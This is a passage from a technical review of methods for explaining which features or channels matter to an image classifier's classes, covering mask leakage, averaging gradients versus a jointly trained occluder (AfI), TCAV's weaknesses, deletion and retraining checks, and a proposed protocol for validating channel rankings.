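Ellinson and colleagues' remedy is to replace hidden values with values drawn at random from the dataset. A hidden temperature then looks like an ordinary temperature, so the classifier can't detect that it is hidden. In the median run, their method marked the switch as important in every case. Training and explaining took 5 seconds, compared with 76 for REAL-X, and the classifier didn't have to learn to predict from every possible selection of features.

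This remedy is less reliable for photographs. It fully prevents leakage only if the replacement values fit the values that remain, but Ellinson and colleagues draw each value independently. Independently drawn pixels look like noise next to an intact object, so the mask's outline stays visible. When the inputs were strongly correlated, their method still marked the switch more than 99 per cent of the time, but those data had only 11 inputs. Their only test on images used handwritten 3s and 8s, and the masks marked the left arcs that distinguish the two digits.

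The same concern applies to the masker that Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) introduce in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*. They train it jointly with a ResNet-18 and fill the hidden regions with noise that matches the image's average brightness and contrast. On ImageNet, the classifier was right on 68.0 per cent of masked images and 69.8 per cent of unmasked ones, while an ordinary ResNet-18 scored 70.2 per cent. Formby and colleagues conclude that the kept regions are sufficient for the predictions, but the classifier could also be using the outline of the noise. They also train the classifier on unmasked images and reward it for forming similar internal representations of both versions, which should discourage this but can't rule it out. They report no test with a separate classifier like the one Jethani and colleagues used.

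A frozen classifier can't learn to decode the class from the masks, though masked images may differ from those it was trained on. Żołna and colleagues keep training their classifier on masked images, but they reward the masker for making the classifier uncertain, so training doesn't encourage the masker to reveal the class.

### From masks to a statement about a class

The simplest class-level summary would be the mean area of the masks for each class, but differences in area could reflect how large the objects appear in the photographs rather than how much of the picture the classifier needs. For example, the masks might keep 10 per cent of the pixels for zebras and 40 per cent for violins only because the zebras appear smaller. The training settings also influence the area. Żołna and colleagues adjusted their penalty until the masks covered about half of the pixels, Stalder and colleagues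 set a minimum and a maximum, and Formby and colleagues pushed the values of every mask towards the same distribution. None of these studies reports areas by class.

Ellinson and colleagues averaged masks over a dataset, but for genes instead of pixels. They trained their method to distinguish four subtypes of breast cancer from the activity of 100 genes, then ranked the genes by their mean mask value over 100 test cases. The top two genes, ESR1 (0.999) and CCNB2 (0.951), both have established links to breast cancer. The third scored 0.827. Averaging makes sense here because each input represents the same gene in every patient. The published ranking combines all four subtypes, so ranking genes by class would require a separate average for each subtype.

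Overlap between the masks of different classes could show which classes share evidence. Stalder and colleagues' table comes closest to testing this, but it reports probabilities instead of overlap and probably includes many nearly empty masks. Dabkowski and Gal found that their masker had learned similar lists of numbers for similar breeds of dog, but those numbers belong to the masker, and the researchers didn't test whether the classifier treats the breeds alike. Even a large overlap in pixels wouldn't show which feature the classes share, since the same patch of fur has both a colour and a texture.

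Looking at the features inside the masks would address the class-level question more directly, but these studies have so far done this only by eye. Stalder and colleagues noticed that a mask for "train" included the tracks and that masks for animals often concentrated on the head. They suggest that VGG-16 learned to use tracks because most training photographs of trains show them.

To look systematically for the features that matter to the class, one could average each channel's response inside and outside the masks over all photographs of trains. Channels that respond much more strongly inside would be candidates. None of these studies reports such a comparison. To test whether the candidates matter, one would still have to switch them off on unmasked photographs and measure how much worse the network recognizes trains.

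## Is a jointly learned explanation better than an average of local ones?

An experimenter who has an explanation for each image can summarize them for the class without further training, as long as the scores belong to channels, concepts or other units that mean the same thing in every image. Wu and colleagues argue that such summaries describe the class poorly, and that an occluder trained on all the images together describes it better. In their experiments, AfI beat one summary of gradients, but much of its advantage seems to come from something other than the joint training.

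### Combining local scores

Suppose a local method scores every channel on every image. A positive score means the channel raises the class's logit, and a negative score means the channel lowers it. The table shows three common summaries of these scores for four invented channels.

| Channel | Scores on the class's images | Mean | Mean absolute value | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | +1 on all | 1 | 1 | 100% |
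| Grass | +3 on half, −3 on half | 0 | 3 | 50% |
| Sky | +0.01 on all | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Mane | +10 on a tenth, 0 on the rest | 1 | 1 | 10% |

The grass channel changes the logit by 3 points on every image, but its mean effect is 0 because it raises the logit on half the images and lowers it on the other half. Ranking channels by mean absolute value puts grass first but doesn't show that its effect changes sign. Ranking them by the share of positive scores puts sky level with stripes, even though the effect of sky is a hundred times smaller.

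Opposite effects on different images can still cancel out in AfI, despite joint training. AfI averages over the images before it sets negative scores to zero, so a neuron whose activation falls by 3 on half the images and rises by 3 on the other half scores 0.

The order of averaging and taking the absolute value also matters. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* averages the pixel scores within a named region of one image and then takes the absolute value. If half the pixels in a region score +3 and half −3, the region gets 0. If the whole region scores +3 in one photograph and −3 in another, it gets 3 in both, so opposite scores don't cancel between photographs.

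The average also depends on how images that lack the feature are counted. Suppose that in 100 photographs of a dog breed, a nose scores 1 in every photograph and a collar scores 5 in the 10 that show one. Averaging over only those 10 gives the collar 5, which ranks it above the nose. This measures how much a collar matters when there is one. Counting the other 90 as zeros lowers its average to 0.5, below the nose, and measures how much collars matter to the class overall.

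### Gradients, Grad-CAM and TCAV

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, turned the gradients of a class's logit into one weight per channel:

weight of a channel = average over positions of (change in the logit / small change in the activation at that position).

Grad-CAM explains one image with a heatmap. It multiplies each channel by its weight, adds up the results and sets negative values to zero. Averaging the weights over a class's images gives a class-level score for each channel.

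In some networks this average loses nothing. If a network averages each channel over its positions and computes every logit as a weighted sum of those averages, the gradient at that layer is the same for every photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues show that Grad-CAM's weights are then proportional to the network's output weights for the class. ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet end this way. VGG-16 has further layers between its last convolutional layer and its logits, so its gradients vary from image to image. Gradients also vary in the earlier layers of all three networks.

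Gradients also handle differences in scale well, unlike AfI's weights. If a channel's responses become ten times larger and the next layer compensates, the gradient falls to a tenth of its value, so the weighted channel stays the same.

TCAV applies gradients to concepts. Its score is the share of class images whose logit rises when their activations move in the concept's direction. This is a share of positive scores, so it has the same weakness as the one in the first table. Kim and colleagues note that one could use the size of the effect instead of its sign.

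At a layer followed only by pooling and a single weighted sum, the gradient is the same for every image. Its sign along any one direction is therefore the same too, so the TCAV score for that direction must be exactly 0 or 1, even if the direction is random. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) observed such scores for concepts that a network didn't use. One of their networks classified bars as vertical or horizontal and got every test image right. The bars were red or green, but their colour was unrelated to the answer. TCAV still reported a significant effect of colour in two of the network's three layers.

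Schrouff and colleagues kept the averaging but changed the local score. They used integrated gradients, which add up the effects of many small steps, and measured how much of the total lay in the concept's direction. The averages were close to zero for irrelevant concepts. For "basketball", TCAV gave a score of 1 to the ball, the hoop, the floor and the jersey alike, 0.91 to perceived race and 0.85 to perceived gender. The new averages ranked the ball first, then the hoop, then the floor and jersey, while the scores for race and gender were no different from those for meaningless directions. Schrouff and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the network is unbiased.

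De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, tested the same weakness on five networks trained to recognize cucumbers, taxis and zebras. To control how much each network relied on the objects, they stamped a coloured letter for the class on 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of its training images. They then tested each network on objects with the wrong letter. The more training images had letters, the more often the network classified by the letter instead of the object. TCAV's scores for the objects were nearly the same for the networks trained with 0 to 75 per cent of images lettered, although those networks relied on the objects to very different degrees. An average that kept the size of each effect followed the networks' accuracy much more closely.

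An average of local explanations can be poor because it discards the size of the effects. A better summary of the same kind of information can fix this.

### AfI's case against averaging

Wu and colleagues raise two objections to class-level explanations built from gradients. First, a gradient gives a linear approximation of the network, which is accurate only close to the image being explained or in the network's last linear layer. Second, examining images separately leaves out what the images of a class have in common.

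The first objection is sound, and averaging doesn't answer it. A feature's gradient is zero once the logit has stopped rising, and averaging many zero gradients still gives zero. But the problem comes from the gradients rather than the averaging. An experimenter can instead average the effects of removing a channel, which involve no linear approximation. For Ghorbani and Zou's Shapley values, the average is exact.

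The second objection is harder to judge. An occluder fitted to one image can exploit details peculiar to that image. Averaging over a thousand images should partly cancel those details and preserve the features that many images share, so the mean score from a thousand separate occluders might look much like the score from a shared one.

One could test this by training a separate occluder for each image, averaging the channel scores, and comparing them with the scores from a shared occluder trained with the same settings. Wu and colleagues don't report this comparison. Their baseline differs from AfI both in using gradients and in treating images separately, so a difference in performance could come from either.

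### Recognizing the class from the meta-detector

Wu and colleagues first compared the two approaches with the test they had used to check the transformations, which they call a distillation test. If the channel weights for a class are right, the meta-detector built from them should respond distinctively to that class. For each of 100 classes, they collected images that the original network classified correctly, half from the class and half from other classes. They then trained a small network, with layers of 32, 16 and 2 units, to tell the class from the rest using the meta-detector's responses, a task on which guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

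The baseline uses gradients averaged over the class's images in place of AfI's scores. The table lists the baseline's accuracy alongside the figures already given for AfI. The last column shows how much of AfI's advantage over the baseline disappears when the occluder is trained without random noise and rotations.

| Network | Averaged gradients | AfI without transformations | AfI | Share of the gain due to transformations |
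|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.0% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 97% |
| GoogLeNet | 83.8% | 89.0% | 98.3% | 64% |
| VGG-16 | 85.3% | 86.8% | 94.7% | 84% |

For ResNet-50, a jointly trained occluder without transformations is only 0.2 points better than averaged gradients. Nearly all of the gain comes from the transformations, but gradients could also be averaged over noisy and rotated copies of each image. Without that comparison, the results support the transformations more than they support fitting one pattern to the whole class. GoogLeNet provides the strongest evidence for AfI, with a gain of 5 points before transformations are added.

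The test also has no control with random weights. A random mixture of a late layer's channels may carry much information about the class, which a small network can learn to extract. The scores of 89 and 96 per cent would be much less impressive if random weights gave 85 per cent than if they gave 55.

The baseline's low score is puzzling. In the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, weighting the channels by their gradients and summing the result over all positions gives the class's logit, apart from a constant. Since the original network classified all the test images correctly, that logit alone should separate most images of the class from the rest. The baseline may have done worse because Wu and colleagues set negative weights to zero, as they do for AfI, or because they used other layers. They don't say which layers the test covers or how they treated negative gradients.

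Even with better controls, the test would measure how much information the channels carry about the class, instead of how much the network relies on them. AfI weights each channel by the difference between its activation on images that the network assigns to the class and its activation on disturbed copies, most of which it doesn't. These weights should favour channels that separate the class from other classes, which is what the small network needs. A simple alternative would be to weight each channel by its mean activation on the class minus its mean activation on other classes. If that did as well as AfI, the test would give no reason to train an occluder.

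### Adding and deleting concepts

The second comparison changes the image and measures the original network's response, so it gives better evidence of what the network uses. Wu and colleagues cut images of a class into segments and grouped similar segments, treating each group as a concept. They scored the concepts with AfI and with TCAV. Then they pasted up to five concepts onto a blank image, starting with the highest score, and separately deleted up to five from the full image in the same order. They recorded the network's accuracy after each step, averaged over the 100 classes.

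The top five concepts in AfI's order recovered more than 74 per cent of the original accuracy in each of the three networks. Deleting the top five reduced accuracy by more than 45 per cent of its original value. Accuracy changed faster with AfI's order than with TCAV's in both versions of the test. Wu and colleagues also plotted results for a random order, a control that the distillation test lacks.

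This is better evidence for AfI, but the comparison is still with TCAV scores, which don't reflect the size of effects. If several concepts have a TCAV score of 1, as four did for "basketball", their order is arbitrary and can easily be worse than AfI's. An average that included effect sizes might have come closer to AfI.

The number of concepts is also an uneven measure of how much of the picture has changed. A method that ranks large segments first will change accuracy quickly because it adds or deletes more pixels, and a random order doesn't correct for this. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues avoid the problem in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* by plotting accuracy against the share of pixels removed.

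### Classes with more than one strategy

A network sometimes uses different channels to recognize different images of the same class. Suppose the logit is 4 · *A* + 4 · *B*. In the first class below, half the images activate only channel *A* and half activate only channel *B*. In the second, every image activates both channels at half that strength.

| | Activations (*A*, *B*) | Fall in logit without *A* | Fall in logit without *B* | Average falls |
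|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split class, first half | (2, 0) | 8 | 0 | |
| Split class, second half | (0, 2) | 0 | 8 | 4 and 4 |
| Uniform class, all images | (1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 4 and 4 |

The averages don't distinguish the two classes, and neither does AfI. In both classes, an occluder that silences both channels lowers each channel's mean activation from 1 to 0, so both channels get the same score. The difference is visible in the individual images before AfI averages them, because under the same occluder half of the split class loses *A* and the other half loses *B*.

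Clustering local explanations can reveal such a split. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) developed SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis) for this purpose in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. SpRAy clusters heatmaps produced by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the model and divides it among the pixels.

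For the class "horse", the method found four groups in an older type of classifier that wasn't a neural network. In one group the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other parts of the sport's setting. In the other two it relied on a source tag printed on the photograph, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. About a fifth of the horse images carried the tag. Averaging over the class would have reduced the tag to about a fifth of its strength and mixed it with the features of ordinary horse pictures.

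The two groups for the tag also show the weakness of clustering by position, which split a single classifier strategy in two. Clustering by channel, as Wang, Su and colleagues did with their routing gates, avoids this problem. An experimenter could then train a separate occluder for each group.

SpRAy also revealed that a neural network had learned to use the padding around photographs to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had padded the photographs' borders to make them square, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed the network's use of padding when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye.

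But a cluster is only a hint, because heatmaps can highlight things that a network doesn't use. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained CNNs to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. One had a watermark on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, one had it on half of each, and one had none. Networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. The probability that they ranked a dog above a cat fell from 92 to 79 per cent when the watermark was no longer associated with either animal.

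Yet five popular methods, including LRP with the settings from the horse study, gave the watermark high importance in all three kinds of network, even the kind trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in importance, while whether it had been a clue to the class during training explained at most 3 per cent. Averaging over more images would not remove an error that occurs on every image. Clark and colleagues took absolute values, so their result applies most directly to summaries that ignore the sign.

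The horse finding holds despite this criticism because Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's decision for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". They also confirmed the padding problem by padding the images differently, which strongly affected the network's output.

### Methods that explain both the image and the class

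Several recent methods produce a local score for each concept and derive the class-level score from the same calculation, so an experimenter can compare one image with the rest of its class. Visual-TCAV, the method behind the experiment with coloured letters, calculates how much each activation contributes to the logit. It then adds up the contributions from the channels that respond to a concept, at the positions where the concept appears. For the class-level result, De Santis and colleagues averaged over 200 images.

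If a concept appears only occasionally, Visual-TCAV averages only over images that contain it. For "church", it measured pews on photographs of interiors and steeples on exteriors. This measures how much pews matter when they are visible, like the figure of 5 for the collar. Visual-TCAV also drops negative contributions when there are more than two classes. That prevents +3 and −3 from cancelling, but it hides the evidence against a class. The network trained with letters on every image had learned to classify anything without a "C" or a "T" as a zebra. A method limited to positive contributions can't show that those two letters count against "zebra".

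*Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification* (Bianchi, Campi and colleagues) removes the need to collect pictures of each concept. The method finds the regions where groups of channels are most active, crops them, and sorts the crops into concepts with the same kind of factorization as CRAFT. It then scores the concepts with Visual-TCAV. Cheese had the highest average score over 100 images for ResNet-50's class "cheeseburger", but salad and fries also mattered. The local scores helped explain why VGG-16 had labelled a volcano as a traffic light. The concept that contributed most was traffic lights hanging from cables, which the network had found in the electricity cables in the photograph.

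When Bianchi and colleagues removed concepts from 5,000 images in order of importance, the class's logit fell about as fast with their method as with CRAFT. The methods differed mainly in how well people understood the concepts. When asked to match an example to the right group of pictures, 216 participants scored 95 per cent with the new method and 69 per cent with CRAFT.

Grobrügge and colleagues compute the class-level score without averaging. They represent each concept by a set of directions in the network's last hidden layer and split every image's activations among the concepts, with a remainder for whatever the concepts don't capture. Because only a weighted sum follows that layer, the contributions of the concepts and the remainder add up to the logit. For the class-level score, they split the class's output weights in the same way. Those weights don't depend on any image, so a concept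 can score highly even if it seldom appears in pictures of the class.

They tested the local scores by deleting and adding concepts in 500 images from ten classes. Their method did better than ACE, an earlier method that ranks concepts by TCAV score, and about as well as or better than the method they had built on. ACE had to delete or add concepts in the same order for every image in a class, while the new method could choose the best order for each image. Part of the gap may therefore come from testing on individual images, which favors local scores. The experiment didn't test the class-level scores.

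Local and class-level scores can also be more useful together than separately. Schrouff and colleagues asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a network would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". People who saw no explanation were right 69 per cent of the time, those who saw only class-level scores 65 per cent, and those who saw both kinds of score 82 per cent. The task put class-level explanations at a disadvantage because it concerned individual pictures, many of them chosen to be difficult. In the husky and wolf experiment with CRAFT, class-level concepts alone helped people a great deal.

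### What the methods cost

An occluder needs only one fit per class, but each step of that fit uses many images. The table compares rough numbers of gradient calculations for a class with 1,300 training images. The number of rounds for AfI is unpublished, so its row assumes 100 rounds, each processing every image and its transformed copy.

| Method | Images | Calculations per image | Total for the class |
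|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged Grad-CAM weights | 1,300 | 1 | 1,300 |
| Visual-TCAV, one layer | 200 | 300 | 60,000 |
| AfI, 100 rounds | 1,300 | 200 | 260,000 |
| Averaged channel masks | 50 | 6,300 | 315,000 |

The channel masks of Fong and colleagues take a lot of compute because each image needs up to 21 searches of 300 steps. Running them on all 1,300 images would take about 8 million steps. On the 50 validation images that Fong and colleagues used, the masks take about as much compute as AfI. Averaging gradients takes far less than either.

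The methods differ in how much calculation they require. AfI has to trace the effect of each change back to the pixels, while the channel masks and Visual-TCAV only need the layers above the one they explain. On a consumer graphics card, Visual-TCAV took between 5 and 30 minutes to explain a class at seven layers, almost regardless of how many concepts De Santis and colleagues tested. A trained occluder provides scores for every layer of the network at once, whereas channel masks require a new search for each layer.

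## How can class-level importance scores be checked?

A method's scores can't be checked against the true ranking of features in a trained network, because nobody knows that ranking. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who knew what mattered to the network would not need to estimate it.

Checks can expose a bad ranking but can't prove that a ranking is right. Comparing methods with each other doesn't show which one is right either. Sarpong and Commey describe an experiment with six methods and four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean the same order). The methods disagree partly because they define importance differently. In the example with two substitutes, one-at-a-time removal gives *a*₁ a score of 0 and the Shapley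 value gives it 3, and both scores are correct by their own definitions.

### Deleting the top-ranked features

The most common check is to delete the highest-ranked features and measure how far accuracy falls. But a picture with parts missing looks unlike anything in the training data, so the network may fail because the picture is unfamiliar rather than because evidence was removed.

Hooker and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent. But new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5 per cent, so the images still contained much of the useful information. A deletion test without a control would have given a random ranking an excellent score.

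Deletion can also make an important object look unimportant. In *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, Karjauv (2026) studied networks that, like ResNet-50, compute each logit as a weighted sum of channel averages. Applying the same weights to each position separately gives a predicted class for every cell of a 7 by 7 grid. Karjauv covered the labelled object in each ImageNet validation photograph and counted how often at least one background cell was assigned the object's class.

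| Class | Network | Object visible | Object covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| all classes | ResNet-50 | 34.5% | 28.7% |
| web site | ResNet-50 | 100% | 100% |
| basketball | Swin | 100% | 96% |
| bearskin (a tall fur hat) | Swin | 100% | 96% |
| jacamar (a tropical bird) | ResNet-50 | 33.3% | 71.8% |
| garden spider | ResNet-50 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| soup bowl | ResNet-50 | 0% | 20% |

Swin is a vision transformer, and the other rows come from a CNN. Karjauv suggests that players and the court are enough to predict "basketball", and military uniforms are enough to predict "bearskin". If so, a network can use the surroundings in place of the object, and covering the ball can make the ball look unimportant.

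The rises for the last three classes are stranger. Foliage might count more strongly as evidence for a jacamar once the bird is hidden, but a test on one photograph of a garden spider suggests that the patch itself can cause a rise. ResNet-50 labelled the background cells "spider web" while the spider was visible, and some of them changed to "garden spider" when a patch covered the animal. When Karjauv instead removed the spider with a generative model, the cells went back to "spider web". Adding the patch to this spiderless picture turned some of them into "garden spider" again, and changing the patch's colour made no difference.

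The experiment used only one photograph, and a single background cell is weak evidence because the class's logit for the whole image may still have fallen sharply. But the experiment is a useful control for any deletion test. If a patch changes the output on a picture that no longer contains the object, the patch is adding or disturbing evidence.

### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues proposed remove and retrain (ROAR) to avoid testing a network on images unlike those it was trained on. They ranked the pixels of every training and test image by estimated importance, replaced the top-ranked share with the average colour, trained new networks from scratch on the altered training images, and measured their accuracy on the altered test images. Because the new networks were trained on images altered in the same way, a fall in accuracy probably means that the deleted pixels held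 information that the remaining pixels lacked.

Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network) are popular methods, but on this test all three did worse than a random ranking at every level of deletion from 10 to 90 per cent. They also did no better than a simple edge filter that ignores the network. Averaging the squared gradients over 15 noisy copies of each image did far better than random, as did taking the variance of the gradients over those copies. When Hooker and colleagues kept the top-ranked pixels and deleted the rest, all the methods scored about the same, so a test of sufficiency would have shown much less about how they differ.

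The retrained network is not the network that the ranking was supposed to explain, though. Suppose there are three inputs:

*x*₁ = signal + noise, *x*₂ = noise, *x*₃ = noise,

where the noise is the same in all three. The original network computes *x*₁ − *x*₂, which leaves the signal. It plainly depends on *x*₂, because setting *x*₂ to zero brings all the noise back. But a network retrained without *x*₂ can compute *x*₁ − *x*₃ and lose nothing, so ROAR would treat *x*₂ as worthless.

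Hooker and colleagues' artificial data have this structure. All 16 inputs share a random disturbance, and only four also contain the signal. Deleting the other 12 quickly ruined a linear model's accuracy, but retrained models were unaffected until the deletion reached the four informative inputs. The original model did depend on the other 12, because the best linear fit uses them to cancel the disturbance. ROAR correctly showed that the data contain enough information without them. Hooker and colleagues instead take the difference in results as evidence that a test without retraining misjudges the ranking.

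Retraining can also introduce an error. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of the missing pixels give the retrained network extra clues, like the leakage from maskers described earlier. For example, a ranking that deletes a bird's outline leaves a bird-shaped gap. This may partly explain why gradients did worse than random deletion, which leaves no shape behind.

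Retraining is even less suitable for checking a ranking of channels, because other channels can learn to replace the removed ones. It would show whether some network of the same design could recognize zebras without those channels, but the ranking is about their importance in the existing network. Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets.

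### Switching off activations instead of painting over pixels

Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, hide parts of an image without retraining the network or choosing a fill colour. Their method gives a CNN the original image and a mask of the positions to hide. After each convolution, it calculates the share of each position's inputs that is still visible. If that share is no higher than a set threshold, it sets every channel at that position to zero before the next convolution.

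The method was tested by searching for the smallest set of pixels that was enough for a network's prediction, using three CNNs and 150 images from each of three datasets. Each set was then pasted onto 100 plain backgrounds to count how often the network still predicted the class. Sets found by switching off activations kept their class 30 to 40 per cent more often on average than sets found by other means, and no single fill colour worked best everywhere. With other photographs as backgrounds, even the sets chosen to preserve at least 90 per cent of the original confidence kept their class only about 20 per cent of the time. For one photograph of an ibex, every fill shown led to a set of pixels that the network classified as "ibex" but that contained no part of the animal, while the set found by switching off activations included part of it.

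The method can't hide a region completely, because filters at the region's border cover both hidden and visible inputs. Chanchal and colleagues set the threshold to zero, so a position is switched off only if all its inputs are hidden. With 3-by-3 filters, a hidden square 7 positions wide therefore shrinks to 5, 3 and then 1 over three layers, and after a fourth layer nothing is switched off. Switching off a position also still replaces its values with zeros, and a position where every channel is zero may be as rare in ordinary photographs as a grey square.

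The method could improve tests that check class-level scores by adding and deleting concepts. Wu and colleagues pasted AfI's top-ranked concepts onto a blank image, which looks nothing like a photograph. Switching off the activations for the rest of the original image instead would show whether their result depends on the blank background.

### Planting the answer

Importance scores can also be checked on images made so that the experimenter knows what separates the classes. *Visual Explanation by Interpretation* (Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars, 2019) introduced an8Flower, a collection of synthetic images of a plant. In the six-class version, the colour of one fixed part of the plant determines the class. In the 12-class version, the class depends on both the colour and the part that has it. A mask for each image marks the region that determines the class. A network that classifies these images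 well has to use that region, because nothing else distinguishes the classes.

Oramas and colleagues used the images to test their own way of selecting features for each class. They measured how strongly each channel in many layers responded to each training image, and scaled the responses so that layers with many channels didn't dominate. They then fitted a weighted sum of all these responses to predict whether the image belonged to the class. They limited the total size of the weights, which pushed most of them to zero, and selected the channels whose weights were not zero.

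Each heatmap was made by tracing the selected features that contributed most on an image back to its pixels. The table gives the average overlap between the heatmaps and the true masks, measured at many brightness thresholds, with 100 being a perfect score.

| Heatmap | 6 classes | 12 classes |
|---|---|---|
| selected features, enlarged activation maps | 16.8 | 16.1 |
| selected features, guided backpropagation | 21.3 | 21.9 |
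| selected features, Oramas and colleagues' version of guided backpropagation | 22.5 | 23.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.5 | 14.8 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 19.9 | 19.4 |

Their full method scored highest on both versions. But the first three rows select features the same way and differ only in how they draw the heatmap, and their scores range from below Grad-CAM's to the highest in the six-class column. The benchmark therefore measures how the heatmap is drawn at least as much as how features are selected, and it puts coarse maps at a disadvantage. It also checks only which part of the image the heatmap highlights, so a method could mark the right petal and still rank the channels in the wrong order.

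Oramas and colleagues tested the selection more directly on four other image datasets, including ImageNet and handwritten digits. Switching off the selected features, between 46 and 248 of them, lowered average accuracy more than switching off random features from the same layers. This test is useful because the method's weighted sum predicts the true labels from the activations, and a channel could help with that prediction without affecting the network's output. But the test removed the features for all classes together, so it doesn't show that the features selected for one class matter especially to that class.

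An8Flower could provide that evidence. An experimenter could remove the top-ranked channels for one flower and see whether the network starts to confuse it with flowers that differ only in colour. The coloured bars and stamped letters in the previous section already provide such evidence for concept scores. Wu and colleagues tested AfI only on ImageNet, where nobody knows which features matter to each class.

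### Randomizing the network

An explanation of a trained network should depend on what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps do in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. They also trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95 per cent of the labels, then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

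Gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and their heatmaps hardly changed even when the weights were random. For integrated gradients, visual inspection and rank correlation gave different results. The outline of a bird stayed visible after the weights in several groups of layers were randomized, but the rank correlation between the signed scores dropped to zero almost at once. Adebayo and colleagues also show that an edge detector, which uses no trained network, produces pictures much like some of these heatmaps, so judging an explanation by eye is unreliable.

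The outcome also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these images because it highlighted the object the network had learned to classify and its maps differed from a random network's. In a photograph with one main object, the object's edges are a plausible explanation for almost any network, which probably makes the original test harder to pass.

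Passing the randomization test is weak evidence that importance scores are accurate. Gradients passed it but did worse than random under ROAR. Guided backpropagation failed the test, yet the best method on an8Flower uses it to draw heatmaps.

To check a ranking of channels, the experimenter should change the test slightly and randomize only the layers above the scored one. Random weights in the scored layer would change what each channel detects, so the ranking would change whatever method produced it. Suppose three channels have activations of 5, 3 and 1 on zebras, and the output layer gives them weights of 1, 4 and 0. They contribute 5, 12 and 0 to the zebra logit. If the random weights are 0, 1 and 6, the contributions become 0, 3 and 6. A ranking by activation is the same in both networks, so it fails the test.

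This version of the test would be especially informative for AfI, which scores channels by how much their raw activation falls. If the same channels ranked highest for "zebra" with random upper layers, their scores would mostly reflect how strongly they respond in general. The test is possible even though the randomized network no longer recognizes zebras, because training an occluder only requires a logit to lower.

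### Manipulated concept images

The checks so far assume that nobody is trying to mislead the experimenter. Brown and Kvinge (2023), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, attacked explanations that rely on collections of concept images. They made small changes to these images without changing the network. This could make TCAV score corgis as important to the class "honeycomb", or stripes as unimportant to "zebra". The changes also worked to some extent on networks they weren't designed for.

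Repeating the calculation with different random comparison images didn't reveal the problem, because the false results were consistent across the 70 sets Brown and Kvinge used. Ordinary random noise in the concept images also shifted the scores, so they can be unreliable even when nobody has interfered.

Brown and Kvinge didn't test AfI, but its concept scores also depend on example images. Its ranking of channels doesn't use those images, so it would be unaffected. A reasonable precaution is to score each concept again with images from an independent source and with a little noise added, and to distrust any conclusion that changes.

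### A protocol for ranking channels

Together, these results suggest the following procedure for a class-level ranking:

1. Before computing any scores, choose the layer, the number of channels to remove and the output to measure. Sarpong and Commey recommend that studies report such choices, because an importance score has no meaning without them.
2. Compute the ranking five times from different random starts.
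3. Divide the class's training images at random into two halves and compute a ranking from each.
4. Switch off the top 20 channels while the network classifies images that played no part in the ranking. Record the effect on the class and on other classes.
5. Do the same with 99 random sets of 20 channels from the same layer, chosen to have a similar average activation.
6. Repeat the removals with each channel's average response in place of zero.

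Steps 2 and 3 test whether the ranking is stable. In a layer of 512 channels, two random lists of 20 share 20 · 20 / 512 = 0.8 channels on average, so an overlap of 12 would be far above chance. But a method that always ranks the most active channels highest would also produce a large overlap. The lists for "zebra" should therefore overlap with each other much more than with the list for "violin".

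If different starts agree but the two halves of the training images don't, the method probably needs more images. A smaller training set can weaken an AfI occluder, so poor agreement between halves may exaggerate the problem. Even perfect agreement doesn't show that the ranking is correct, because every run could have the same error.

Steps 4 and 5 test whether the network depends on the channels. If removing the top 20 does more damage than removing any of the 99 random sets, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 100. If the damage is small, the ranking may be wrong, or it may include only one of two channels that can substitute for each other. Damage to every class would suggest that the channels are important in general, not especially to zebras.

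ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, which limits how precisely accuracy can be measured for a single class. When accuracy is near 50 per cent, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so a difference of 10 points in one class could easily be noise. Averaging over 100 classes reduces the standard error to about 0.7 points. Measuring the fall in the logit on each image also helps, because the logit can change even when the predicted label does not.

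Step 6 guards against misleading results caused by unnatural input inside the network. If a conclusion holds when features are replaced with zeros but not when they are replaced with their average responses, it may be due to the replacement value.

The table shows how far published work has gone with steps 4 and 5.

| Method | Removal of what ranks highest | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AfI (Wu and colleagues) | concepts deleted from images, no channels | random order and TCAV's order |
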